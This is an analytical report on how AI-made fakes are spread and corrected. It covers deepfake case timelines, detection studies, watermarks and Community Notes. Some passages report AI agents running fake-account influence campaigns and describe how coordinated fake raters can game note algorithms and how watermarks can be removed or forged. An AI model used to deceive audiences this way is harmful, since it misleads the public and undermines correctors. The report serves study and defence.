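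CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) gives the stock prices, which recovered about 15 minutes before the fire department spoke. Traders may have seen other users' doubts, or noticed that nobody else in Washington was reporting a blast. Not all broadcasters were as careful, and India's Republic TV aired the picture before retracting the story.

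In a fake audio recording of September 28, 2023, the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seem to discuss how to rig Slovakia's election. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the recording spread.

- **12:05 p.m.** Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards the clip on Telegram from a hidden account.
- **About 3:00.** Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook.
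- **3:45.** Fact-checkers at AFP start work.
- **About 4:00.** The police publish a warning about AI-made videos and recordings.
- **Shortly before 10:00.** AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic. Facebook labels the clip the same day.

The police warning therefore took about four hours and the fact-check almost ten. AFP counted more than 100,000 views of the clip, around half of them from Marček's posts. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that a fake needs someone with an audience to distribute it.

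*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) reports that the two supposed speakers quickly denied the conversation, but guilty people would have denied it too. AFP's fact-checker Robert Barca knew of no affordable, reliable test for AI-made audio and had to consult outside experts. Slovakia's ban on election coverage just before a vote also made it harder for the press to spread the correction.

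Like Simon and Altay, De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that the clip decided the election. People thought it had partly because Šimečka led in the exit polls and then lost. Supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls had probably overstated Šimečka's lead.

After the US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, the state-aligned *Tehran Times* posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed destroyed radar equipment at a US base in Qatar. Taipei Times (2026) reported on March 10 that researchers had traced the picture to a Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain. The correction therefore took at most ten days.

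DW matched the "before" picture to an image from February 2025, down to the positions of the parked vehicles. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that Google's detection tool had found an invisible AI watermark in the "after" picture. Misbar and BBC Verify also debunked the claim. All of them worked from a distance, since no one at the base was likely to publish photographs of its radar in wartime. Iranian missiles had hit both bases, so the fake exaggerated real attacks.

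On October 20, 2026, a day after early voting opened in Texas, AI-generated videos falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexually assaulting a former pupil. Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reported on October 23 that the real former student had denied the accusation and called the videos fake, so the denial came within about three days.

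MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes the same tactic against a second Democratic Senate candidate. Using a real person's name and photograph makes an accusation more believable, but that person can also deny it, which helps those trying to correct it.

A rumor that didn't involve AI spread in much the same way that season. On Election Day, a user who posted jokes and parodies claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, and other users reposted the claim almost 10,000 times. The FBI denied it. The pictures posted with it were real, but they showed an FBI vehicle from Atlanta and ballots from San Francisco, according to *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a roundup by Chinese state television's 央视新闻.

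A few days before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings circulated in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Bullrich's party quickly dismissed them as fabricated, possibly with AI. Melconian at first kept silent and later neither admitted nor denied that the voice was real. Brookings reports that nobody has established whether AI made the recordings, so they may not be fakes.

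| Case | Who settled it | Time from first known post |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon picture | Fire department | Under 2 hours |
| Slovak recording | AFP | 10 hours |
| Satellite picture | Fact-checkers and researchers | At most 10 days |
| Talarico videos | The real former student | About 3 days or less |
| Melconian recordings | Nobody | Never |

How long a correction takes seems to depend more on who could know the facts than on how someone made the fake. Firefighters in Arlington could check for an explosion in minutes, much as the fire department near Tokyo Bay could investigate the "harmful rain". The Slovak fake was of a private conversation with no outside witnesses, so AFP would have had much the same problem if a human impersonator had made it. The Pentagon and Slovak fakes were both corrected faster than the 14-hour median for false rumors in Zubiaga and colleagues' sample. But they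 are famous cases that drew many correctors at once, and an ordinary fake would probably take longer to correct.

### The fakes that nobody caught

A fake enters a dataset only after a contributor writes a note about it, a fact-checker investigates it, or a reporter takes an interest in it, so the datasets leave out fakes that nobody doubted. The skeptics' counts from the 2024 elections have the same limit.

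The size of the error depends on how likely people are to catch an AI fake compared with other falsehoods. If they catch both equally often, the counts give the right share, even if people miss most of each. If they catch AI fakes less often, the true share is higher than the counted one. The table applies this to Meta's count of less than 1 percent for the 2024 elections and Brookings' finding that 6 percent of some 1,300 false claims checked by PolitiFact involved AI.

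| Chance of catching an AI fake, compared with another falsehood | True share if the count is 1 percent | True share if the count is 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 percent | 6 percent |
| Half | 2 percent | 11 percent |
| One fifth | 5 percent | 24 percent |
| One tenth | 9 percent | 39 percent |

Nobody knows which row is right. A checker can find the original of a miscaptioned photograph with an image search, but a wholly AI-made picture has no original, which is a reason to favor one of the lower rows. People also wrongly flag real images as false, which raises the count. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that this happened during the Iran war.

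People can also correct an AI fake without realizing that AI made it. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, about 40 percent of the notes on AI-generated images didn't mention AI. A keyword count would therefore undercount AI fakes, even though people had corrected the ones it missed.

Fakes that nobody disputes are the main problem for the skeptics, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly. A false picture of an explosion in Washington soon reaches people there who can see that nothing happened, so a convincing national fake would have to fool everyone in a position to know better. A cloned voice in a town council race might reach nobody who checks, and Brookings expects fakes in local contests to be harder to detect. De Nadal and Jančárik point to encrypted messaging apps as another blind spot. Even political ads made with AI are hard to count. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead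 of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project found 220 of them, worth more than $137 million, and called the total "almost certainly" too low.

Undetected fakes do not weaken the skeptics' arguments about limited attention and weak persuasion, because those arguments do not rely on counting fakes. They also do not weaken the claim that no AI fake visibly swung a national election in 2024. They do undermine the stronger claim that AI fakes are rare everywhere, and they make correction look more successful than it is, because nobody has corrected them.

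Researchers could estimate how many fakes they miss by having two teams independently search the same random sample of posts. Suppose one team finds 40 fakes and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's fakes, so it probably found about half of all the fakes in the sample. That implies a total of about 60, of which both teams missed about 10. But if both teams look for the same glitches, they will miss the same convincing fakes and the estimate will be too low.

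Watermarks offer a more independent check. In 13 of Full Fact's cases, the picture or video carried a Google watermark that only Google's detection tool could find. Scanning a random sample of posts for such marks could find fakes that no one had spotted, but only fakes made with tools that add watermarks.

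## Fake crowds, impersonated officials and overloaded fact-checkers

According to the corrector model, AI will do much of its damage to the people who correct false claims. Investigators have documented attacks on bystanders, officials and fact-checkers, and researchers have tested how easily fake raters could manipulate crowd-written notes. Most of the AI-run campaigns with published figures reached few people, and some of the most effective takeovers of trusted channels did not involve AI.

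### Bystanders and fake crowds

AI-run accounts can fake a majority and also bury honest denials. Suppose 40 residents reply to a post claiming that a bridge has collapsed, and 30 of them say it is wrong. Someone who reads ten replies at random will typically see seven or eight denials. If an operator then adds 160 accounts that agree with the post, the same reader will typically see one or two.

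The campaigns closest to this description came to light in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, groups in China, Iran and Israel used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. US officials said it was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the groups was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections.

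IntelEye's co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked and their comments were not very successful. The company describes the work as defensive research and denies running influence campaigns, so it has a reason to play down the results.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed real experts, including some of the Council's own, who had never agreed to take part.

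| Campaign | Use of AI | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| IntelEye, 2026 | Agents commenting from about 1,000 working accounts | "Not very successful", according to the company |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Social media posts and replies | Few views per post, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Chinese posts against US data centers, 2026 | Posts about energy prices and local effects | No meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity |
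| "Stop News", Russia, 2025 | Images and short videos | Limited views, with 172 followers for its main Africa-focused X account |

OpenAI also reported the last two results. It placed the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. *Cheap Tricks*, a review by the social network analysis company Graphika, likewise found that some AI-enabled operations rely on mass-produced, low-quality posts that get minimal engagement. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

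Other operators invent journalists and think tanks, so a bystander who rebuts a rumor by linking to a news article could cite a reporter who does not exist. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI shut down an Iranian network that had created seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. OpenAI also shut down a Russian group that ran a fake Latin American think tank, and some of the group's helpers did not know whom they were working for.

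These cases support the skeptics' view that audiences are harder to produce than posts. But OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and operators can download other models and run them privately. Low national reach is also weak evidence of what would happen in a local emergency. Fewer than 800 tweets took either side of the Lakemba rumor, so 1,000 accounts posting once each would have outnumbered both the believers and the deniers. Those accounts would still have needed readers, since a handful of tweets generated most of the sharing.

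Suspicion of bots makes genuine denials easier to dismiss, and it can rest on false claims. In October 2026, social media users claimed that strikes on the data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, in posts involving Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

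Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor for accounts that coordinate in unlikely ways, and that outsiders audit the results. Because this monitoring looks at behavior, nobody has to rule on whether a post is true. They also suggest optional labels on posts that probably come from swarms, though a swarm could file false reports to get honest users labeled. Platforms have a financial reason to act slowly, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. In a local emergency, readers can protect themselves more simply by giving more weight to people they already know.

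### Fake raters on crowd-written notes

X publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, so a large one-sided crowd should have little influence over which notes are published. But an operator could run accounts that appear to belong to opposing sides.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested how many notes such accounts could get published, using past data rather than the live site. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7 percent of the notes scoring below the median over the publication threshold. The attack works best on borderline notes. It could lift up to about three in ten of all the notes below the threshold, but none that raters had already judged clearly unhelpful.

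Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. These figures describe only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. As part of the study, X added a check that asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes and holds back a note if its score among them differs too much from its overall score. If X samples 1 percent of contributors, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts. The researchers did not measure how the full set of safeguards performs against a real attack.

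Maintaining accounts makes up nearly all of an attacker's estimated cost, so AI that casts ratings faster would save almost nothing. AI that makes accounts behave like separate people would help the attacker more, because X's safeguards look for accounts that behave alike.

Blocking a good note is easier than publishing a bad one, because a note needs support from both sides and an attacker only has to reduce support from one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 20 percent of the raters coordinated to vote down good notes of one political leaning, the algorithm published none of those notes, while other notes were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized and mostly rated notes from one side, about 5 percent could be enough to block 90 percent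 of the targeted notes. Even without an attack, the algorithm left roughly 30 to 40 percent of good notes unpublished.

A fifth of X's raters would be more than 200,000 accounts, but attackers need to rate only the notes they care about. Laprevotte found that the median published note had 57 ratings, a fifth of which is about 11. The simulation does not show that 11 accounts would be enough, because its saboteurs succeeded partly by being so numerous that the filter for unreliable raters no longer flagged them as unusual.

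Laprevotte's replay of X's data gives a more direct comparison, and also tests the proposed rule for publishing more notes.

| Attack | Share of targets, X's current system | Share of targets, with Laprevotte's rule added |
|---|---|---|
| One established account blocks a note | 24.4 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Five accounts get a note published | 4.0 percent | 17.7 percent |

Requiring agreement across camps therefore resists false notes much better than it resists attempts to block accurate ones. Loosening the rule would make accurate notes harder to block but false notes easier to publish. In a crisis, a blocked note leaves a false rumor uncorrected, while a false note could label a true warning as false.

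The large number of AI-written notes makes sabotage easier, because it has left fewer honest raters for each note. Ten coordinated accounts make up 20 percent of a note's raters if 40 other people have rated it, but 28 percent if the number of other raters falls by 35 percent, to 26.

Truong and colleagues point out that a platform could detect successful sabotage by watching for a sudden drop in the share of one side's notes that get published. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent. This works only if the platform sorts notes by leaning correctly, which the algorithm often failed to do.

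The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advised Meta to leave countries with a history of large coordinated disinformation networks out of the expansion until it could show that its safeguards work. The board expects AI to worsen the problem. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would consider the board's criteria, but it did not commit to leaving out any country.

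### Officials whose voices and accounts others can use

On April 23, 2013, eight days after the Boston bombing, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the main Twitter account of the Associated Press. At 1:07 p.m. they falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index fell by about 140 points within minutes.

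AP could not use the hacked account to correct the report, so its journalists and its other accounts announced the hack. Obama's press secretary, Jay Carney, told reporters that the president was fine, and Twitter suspended the account. The index recovered within minutes of the false post. The correction was fast because AP had other ways to reach the public and reporters were already inside the White House.

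The hackers did not need AI, since people believed the account. The market fell roughly 1 percent after their crude sentence appeared on a trusted source, compared with a quarter of a percent after a realistic AI-made picture of the Pentagon came from a doubtful one in 2023. Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially since traders were already nervous after the Boston bombing and automated trading programs react to headlines.

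An official channel can also spread false information without an attacker. On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile.

- **8:07 a.m.** The alert goes out. The governor learns within about two minutes that it is false.
- **8:20.** The agency tweets that there is no threat.
- **8:24.** The governor tweets the same thing, having been unable to remember his Twitter login.
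- **8:45.** The agency sends a second alert to phones, retracting the first.

The correction to Hawaii's false alert took 13 minutes to reach people who followed the agency on Twitter and 38 minutes to reach those who relied on their phones. A correction has to reach the people who received the false alert, which usually means sending it through the same channel. Hawaii later required a second person to confirm an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance.

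AI lets impostors copy an official's voice as well as the official's name. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. That summer the State Department reported that someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. A US official told reporters that the attempts had failed. These impostors targeted individuals, but others could use the same method to give a journalist a false confirmation or denial of a rumor.

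The cloned Biden robocall of January 2024 urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary two days later. The state attorney general's office said the next day, before the vote, that the recording appeared to be artificial. As with the AP hack, it helped that the person impersonated was famous and had staff ready to deny the call. A county sheriff might take longer to learn of a fake, particularly if the calls went to only a few hundred homes.

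Fake accounts pose a simpler problem. In April 2023, after Twitter removed its old verification badges, New York City's government posted that its account was authentic. An impostor replied that its own account was the only authentic one. Readers could not tell from the posts alone which account was real, but they could have checked the city's website, which listed its accounts.

Officials can defend themselves by publishing the same statement in several places, listing their accounts on a government website and asking reporters to call back on a known number. These precautions can take time, but messages written in advance, like WestJet's, save some of it because staff then only have to confirm the facts and the sender.

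### Floods aimed at fact-checkers

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, sends its fakes to fact-checkers. *Operation Overload*, the first of three reports by the Finnish research company CheckFirst, describes how the operators forged graffiti, videos and screenshots and spread them on Telegram, X and their own websites. They then emailed newsrooms to ask whether the material was real. CheckFirst concluded that they wanted to waste journalists' time and to spread their stories through the articles that debunked them. More than 20 fact-checking organizations shared the messages they had received.

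The second aim partly succeeded. Nordot reported in 2024 that fact-checkers had published more than 250 articles mentioning the campaign's false stories within a few months. Some of the emails asked recipients to share their verdicts widely.

CheckFirst says the third report recorded over 700 targeted emails and nearly 600 fake items since September 2024, about two new items a day. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* attributes the growth to free AI software.

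Two items a day would not overwhelm fact-checkers who pool what they receive, since one of them can investigate each item for all. Deciding whether to publish is harder. A debunk can give a fake its first real audience, but if fact-checkers say nothing and the fake spreads later, no correction will be available. Waiting until a claim has an audience avoids the first problem but delays the correction. Fact-checkers could also publish a single article exposing the whole campaign, which would give each fake less publicity.

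Platforms affect how many of the fakes spread further. According to WIRED, TikTok said it had removed the accounts the researchers identified. The researchers found that Bluesky had suspended 65 percent of the fake accounts but that X had done little.

AI also helps fact-checkers. Full Fact (2026) says its AI tools let small teams work "at internet scale". Tools that group copies of the same claim should help most against large numbers of near-identical fakes.

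### If false narratives doubled

Fact-checkers covered 63 of the 135 midterm narratives that Wack and colleagues studied, or 47 percent. If AI doubled the number of narratives and fact-checkers still covered only 63, coverage would fall to about 23 percent.

Doubling the supply of falsehoods could double the number that become prominent over a campaign, even if public attention is fixed. Skeptics would reply that the researchers excluded narratives that barely spread, so each of the 135 had won some public attention, and new narratives would mostly displace old ones and leave coverage near 47 percent. But attention limits how many stories people can follow at once, not how many they follow over a whole campaign. If AI-made stories replaced one another twice as fast, there could be 270 by the end of the season, each with a smaller audience. Fact-checks that take four days would then miss even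 more of the sharing.

Fact-checkers' capacity is not quite fixed either. The researchers found 164 fact-checks of those 63 narratives, or about 2.6 each, so fact-checkers could have checked more than the 135 if they had never covered the same narrative twice.

| Situation | Prominent narratives | Narratives checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 midterms | 135 | 63 | 47 percent |
| Supply doubles, but attention is fixed | 135 | 63 | 47 percent |
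| Prominent narratives double | 270 | 63 | 23 percent |
| Prominent narratives double, and nobody repeats a check | 270 | 164 | 61 percent |

The last row is an upper limit that nobody could reach, because some claims are very hard to check and repeated fact-checks are useful when outlets have different audiences or catch one another's mistakes. Still, it shows that coordination could offset much of an increase. Choosing claims by popularity would also help. Only 14 of the 26 narratives that spread fastest in their first day got a fact-check, although 63 checks would have been enough to cover all 26 twice.

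### Damage from politics and lost funding

Coverage also falls if there are fewer fact-checkers. If they checked a fifth fewer narratives, coverage would drop from 47 to 37 percent, the same as if the number of narratives rose by a quarter.

The evidence that fact-checkers are losing capacity is stronger than the evidence of an AI-driven surge in falsehoods. Many fact-checking organizations have cut staff. The Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less money. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) reported that fact-checkers would be denied US visas. Full Fact has handled more AI-related cases, but this does not show that the total number of prominent falsehoods grew.

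AI voices that impersonate officials have also done little known harm so far compared with the closure of government teams that answered rumors. Crowd-written notes are a partial exception to this decline, because X and Meta have expanded them while other correction channels shrank. The notes are published slowly and have too few raters, but these main problems existed before AI writers.

The two kinds of damage can make each other worse. Governments and universities have closed some teams that used to expose foreign influence campaigns. With fewer people looking, a low count of AI-run crowds is weaker evidence that such crowds are rare.

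## Recordings as evidence when fakes are convincing

Most successful corrections rely on something other people can check, such as an older copy of a photograph, a satellite image or a witness. Better fakes weaken checks that examine the file itself much more than checks that look for independent records of the same event.

### How a verifier traces a picture

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a collapsed bridge and says that a flood destroyed it this morning. A verifier would typically work through these steps:

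1. Search for older copies. If the same picture appeared two years ago in another country, the caption is false and the check is over.
2. Ask whoever took the picture for the original file and for any others taken at the same spot. The metadata, the data stored with the file, usually include the device and the time.
3. Match the place, by comparing buildings, hills and road markings with maps and satellite images.
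4. Match the time, using shadows, weather and the height of the river.
5. Look for signs of manipulation, by eye or with software.
6. Look for independent records, such as other people's pictures, live streams and witnesses.

A search for older copies can't distinguish a picture made entirely by AI from a genuine new one, because it finds nothing in either case. A forger can also edit the date in a file and generate extra frames to go with the picture. Checking a picture against its stated location still exposes careless fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues reproduce a Community Note that refuted an AI-generated picture by showing that the building in it did not match satellite images of the stated location. But a forger who starts with a real photograph of a bridge and uses AI to make the bridge look broken in the middle will pass that test.

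The last step is the hardest to defeat, because a forger cannot control what strangers filmed. Forgers can now produce corroborating recordings on demand, as Rini feared, but a verifier can ask who filmed each one. Ten clips from ten new accounts are weaker evidence than one from a resident the verifier can phone.

Public events therefore leave much better evidence than private ones, such as the supposed conversation in the Slovak recording. If a bridge is standing, hundreds of people can photograph it.

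### How well people and software spot fakes

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of AI-made faces and reports that untrained people were often little better than guessing at spotting high-quality ones. According to *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), listeners cannot reliably identify synthetic speech even when they know that some of what they hear is fake, and viewers of fake video overestimate their skill at spotting it.

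In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can spot newer AI-generated video. They used seven AI models released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged whether muted five-second clips were real. They correctly identified 52.6 percent of the AI clips and 76 percent of the genuine ones.

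The volunteers did better than the paper suggests when it calls 52.6 percent barely above chance. They called 53 percent of the AI clips fake but only 24 percent of the real ones, whereas someone guessing at random would call both fake equally often. They could not, however, tell real footage from the clips LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real video. They called those clips fake 25.2 percent of the time, about as often as real ones. Viewers at home have some advantages over these volunteers, since they can hear the sound and look up the event.

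Detection software did badly too. A detector's score is how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best of nine detectors scored 69.7 percent on the new clips, and another scored 49.8 percent, down from 94.3 percent on an older collection. The table compares people with one of the nine, PwTF-DVD.

| Model that made the clips | AI clips that people caught | Score of the detector |
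|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 25.2 percent | 79.5 percent |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5 percent | 26.7 percent |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5 percent | 34.5 percent |

A score far below 50 percent means that the detector rated the fakes as more likely to be real than the real videos. People and software also failed on different clips, so using both should help. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which combining human and software judgments improved accuracy, although wrong answers from the software also misled people.

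All nine detectors had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. Retraining the best one on clips from one new model raised its score to at least 93 percent on three commercial generators, but retraining it on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered its average. Detectors can catch up with new generators, but only after their developers have collected the right examples.

Chrysidis and colleagues found the same problem in still images over three years. They ran six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images from CONVEX, their collection of posts with Community Notes, and on an equal number of genuine but miscaptioned images. The most accurate, the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini, was right 69.9 percent of the time. The specialized detector RINE caught 75 percent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, another general-purpose model, fell from 82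 to 62 percent over the same period. False alarms on genuine images stayed roughly level.

The real decline may be smaller than the measured one, because some systems could have been trained on the older images. The researchers also tested every system as released, and retraining one on recent fakes would probably improve its results.

Audio may be the hardest case, as it was for Full Fact's fact-checkers. Jackson and Conroy (2024) report in *Apocalypse later?* that a forger can clone a voice for pennies from a few minutes of recordings. Experts they consulted called some detection tools "less accurate than a coin flip" and feared that platforms relying on them would remove a genuine recording.

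### What provenance data prove

Provenance data avoid this guesswork, because the tool that makes a file records where it came from at the start.

Under C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera or editing program attaches a history to a file and signs it with a cryptographic key. If anyone later alters the picture or the history, the signature no longer matches. A valid record proves that the holder of the key vouched for this exact file, but someone could still have staged the scene. Screenshots do not carry the record, and neither do copies from websites that discard metadata.

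Google's SynthID is a watermark hidden in the image, sound or video itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Finding one is strong evidence that a participating AI tool made or altered the file. But the EBU warns that internet users have built tools they say can remove it. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites attacks that erased up to 99 percent of a watermark's signal, and others that forged watermarks on genuine work. Forgery is more worrying for correctors, because a false AI mark on real footage of a crime would give the culprit grounds to call it fake.

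Adoption has grown quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would make its C2PA records easier for other companies' tools to read, add SynthID to its images and release a public checking tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that the coalition has more than 6,000 members and affiliates, and that OpenAI was the first major rival to embed Google's watermark. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes an earlier agreement with the chipmaker NVIDIA to mark some AI video.

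Fact-checkers already use these tools. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) concluded that the video was AI-generated because OpenAI's tool had found a SynthID watermark in it. For a video of a shark beside a Florida dock, Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026) combined an AI label from Meta, the creator's disclaimers on TikTok and Facebook, and results from detectors, one of which put the chance that the video was AI-generated at 85.4 percent.

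Watermarks cannot identify output from generators that do not add them. Three of the seven models in Shykula and colleagues' test were open-source, including LTX 2.3, and Germani and Spitale point out that such models may add no watermark. Someone who sets out to deceive will choose a model without one.

A watermark scan and a detector therefore fail in different ways. Suppose that 1,000 pictures of a flood are circulating and AI made 100 of them. The detector in the table has GPT-5-mini's error rates from the CONVEX test. Suppose also that the scan finds a mark in 40 of the AI pictures, because the other 60 either came from tools that don't add one or have lost their mark, and that nobody has forged a mark on a real picture.

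| | Detector | Watermark scan |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures flagged | 55 | 40 |
| Genuine pictures flagged | 136 | 0 |
| Chance that a flagged picture is AI-made | 29 percent | 100 percent |
| Chance that an unflagged picture is AI-made | 6 percent | 6 percent |

A picture that the scan flags is almost certainly AI-made, but a flag from the detector is only a reason to look further. Neither can rule out that a picture is AI-made, since the chance of that was only 10 percent before the checks.

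A true claim can also come with an AI-made picture. An emergency agency might use AI to draw a map of a real evacuation route, and an "AI-generated" label could lead people to ignore it. Germani and Spitale also worry that people will trust whatever has no label. That would be a serious mistake, because most of the misleading images and videos in CONVEX were genuine recordings with false captions, and a watermark scan would find nothing in them. C2PA records could help with those, since a signed date would show that a picture captioned as today's flood was taken two years ago.

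### Does crying "deepfake" work?

In experiments with 15,287 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno were the first to test whether politicians can benefit from the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron predicted. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the five studies others watched the video. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story or video fake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and in another the politician blamed opponents.

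Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that dismissing real video as fake doesn't work. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of two US state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the clip was a deepfake.

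| Experiment | Evidence | Compared with | Effect of calling it fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Text | Silence | Support rose 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Video | Silence | No clear effect |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2022 | Text | Silence | Support rose 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2022 | Video | Silence | Support rose 0.14 standard deviations, but only when the politician blamed opponents |
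| Grohmann and colleagues, 2024 | Video | Apology | Leadership ratings rose 1.2 points on a seven-point scale |

The German result looks much larger, but the deepfake claim was compared with an apology, which hurts a politician more than silence because it admits the offense. Viewers who read the claim were more likely to think that the clip was fake, but this accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. Much of the rest may reflect the harm done by confessing to being drunk at work. The German participants also knew nothing about the politicians, whereas half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers.

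Video evidence protected accusers in 2021 and 2022. The participants in these experiments had not seen the video generators of 2026, so the protection may have weakened since.

Calling a true story fake may also gain a politician little more than simply denying it. In another of the American experiments, a politician who blamed misinformation gained more support than one who apologized, but not significantly more than one who simply denied the story. This fits Simon and Altay's view that the dividend is older than AI. The gain in support was small in that experiment, and it disappeared when participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim.

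### A real crowd and a real hand

In August 2024 Donald Trump accused Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential race, of using AI to fake a crowd at a Detroit airport. BBC's *Trump falsely claims Harris crowd was faked*, The Daily Beast and Joffe-Block's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally* (2024) together report most of what happened.

- **August 7, 6:28 p.m.** A campaign worker photographs thousands of people in front of Harris's plane. Another posts the picture on X the same day.
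- **August 10.** The filmmaker Dinesh D'Souza posts a photograph from the rally, circles parts of the plane and asks whether the reflection looks real.
- **August 11.** Trump writes that Harris "A.I.'d" the picture and that nobody was there. The Harris campaign replies with video of the crowd.
- **August 12.** Širovnik (2024), in *No, crowd at U.S. Vice President Kamala Harris' rally was not 'fake'*, rates the claim false.
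- **August 14.** A reporter asks Trump about the claim. Trump does not withdraw it and answers, "I can't say what was there, who was there."

Fact-checkers explained each supposed sign of AI. Poynter (2024) asked Hany Farid, an image analysis specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, about the glow around people's heads.

| Supposed sign of AI | Explanation | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
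| The plane reflects no crowd | The plane was angled away from the crowd | Jackson and Conroy |
| The tail has no number | Footage from other events shows the plane without one too | BBC |
| Some hands look distorted | People were sharing a low-resolution copy | Joffe-Block |
| Heads seem to glow | The hangar's lighting was unusual | Poynter |

BBC reporters also examined the metadata of what the campaign said was the original file. Payne (2024) obtained an original from the campaign's photographer for *Image Of Kamala Harris' August 8, 2024 Detroit Rally*. But the campaign was the accused party, and people can edit metadata. Farid's software found no trace of AI, but this adds only a little because detectors miss many fakes. The strongest evidence came from sources independent of the campaign. Reporters from NPR and the BBC were in the crowd, news agencies had their own photographs, and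 the *Detroit Free Press* had streamed the rally live.

The campaign answered Trump within a day, and the evidence against his accusation was extremely strong. Even so, VERIFY, a fact-checking service, counted more than 14 million views for one post repeating it. Nobody measured how many people believed the accusation before or after the corrections. Jackson and Conroy point out that Trump was denying a rival's popularity rather than evading blame for misconduct, so the case differs somewhat from what Chesney and Citron had in mind.

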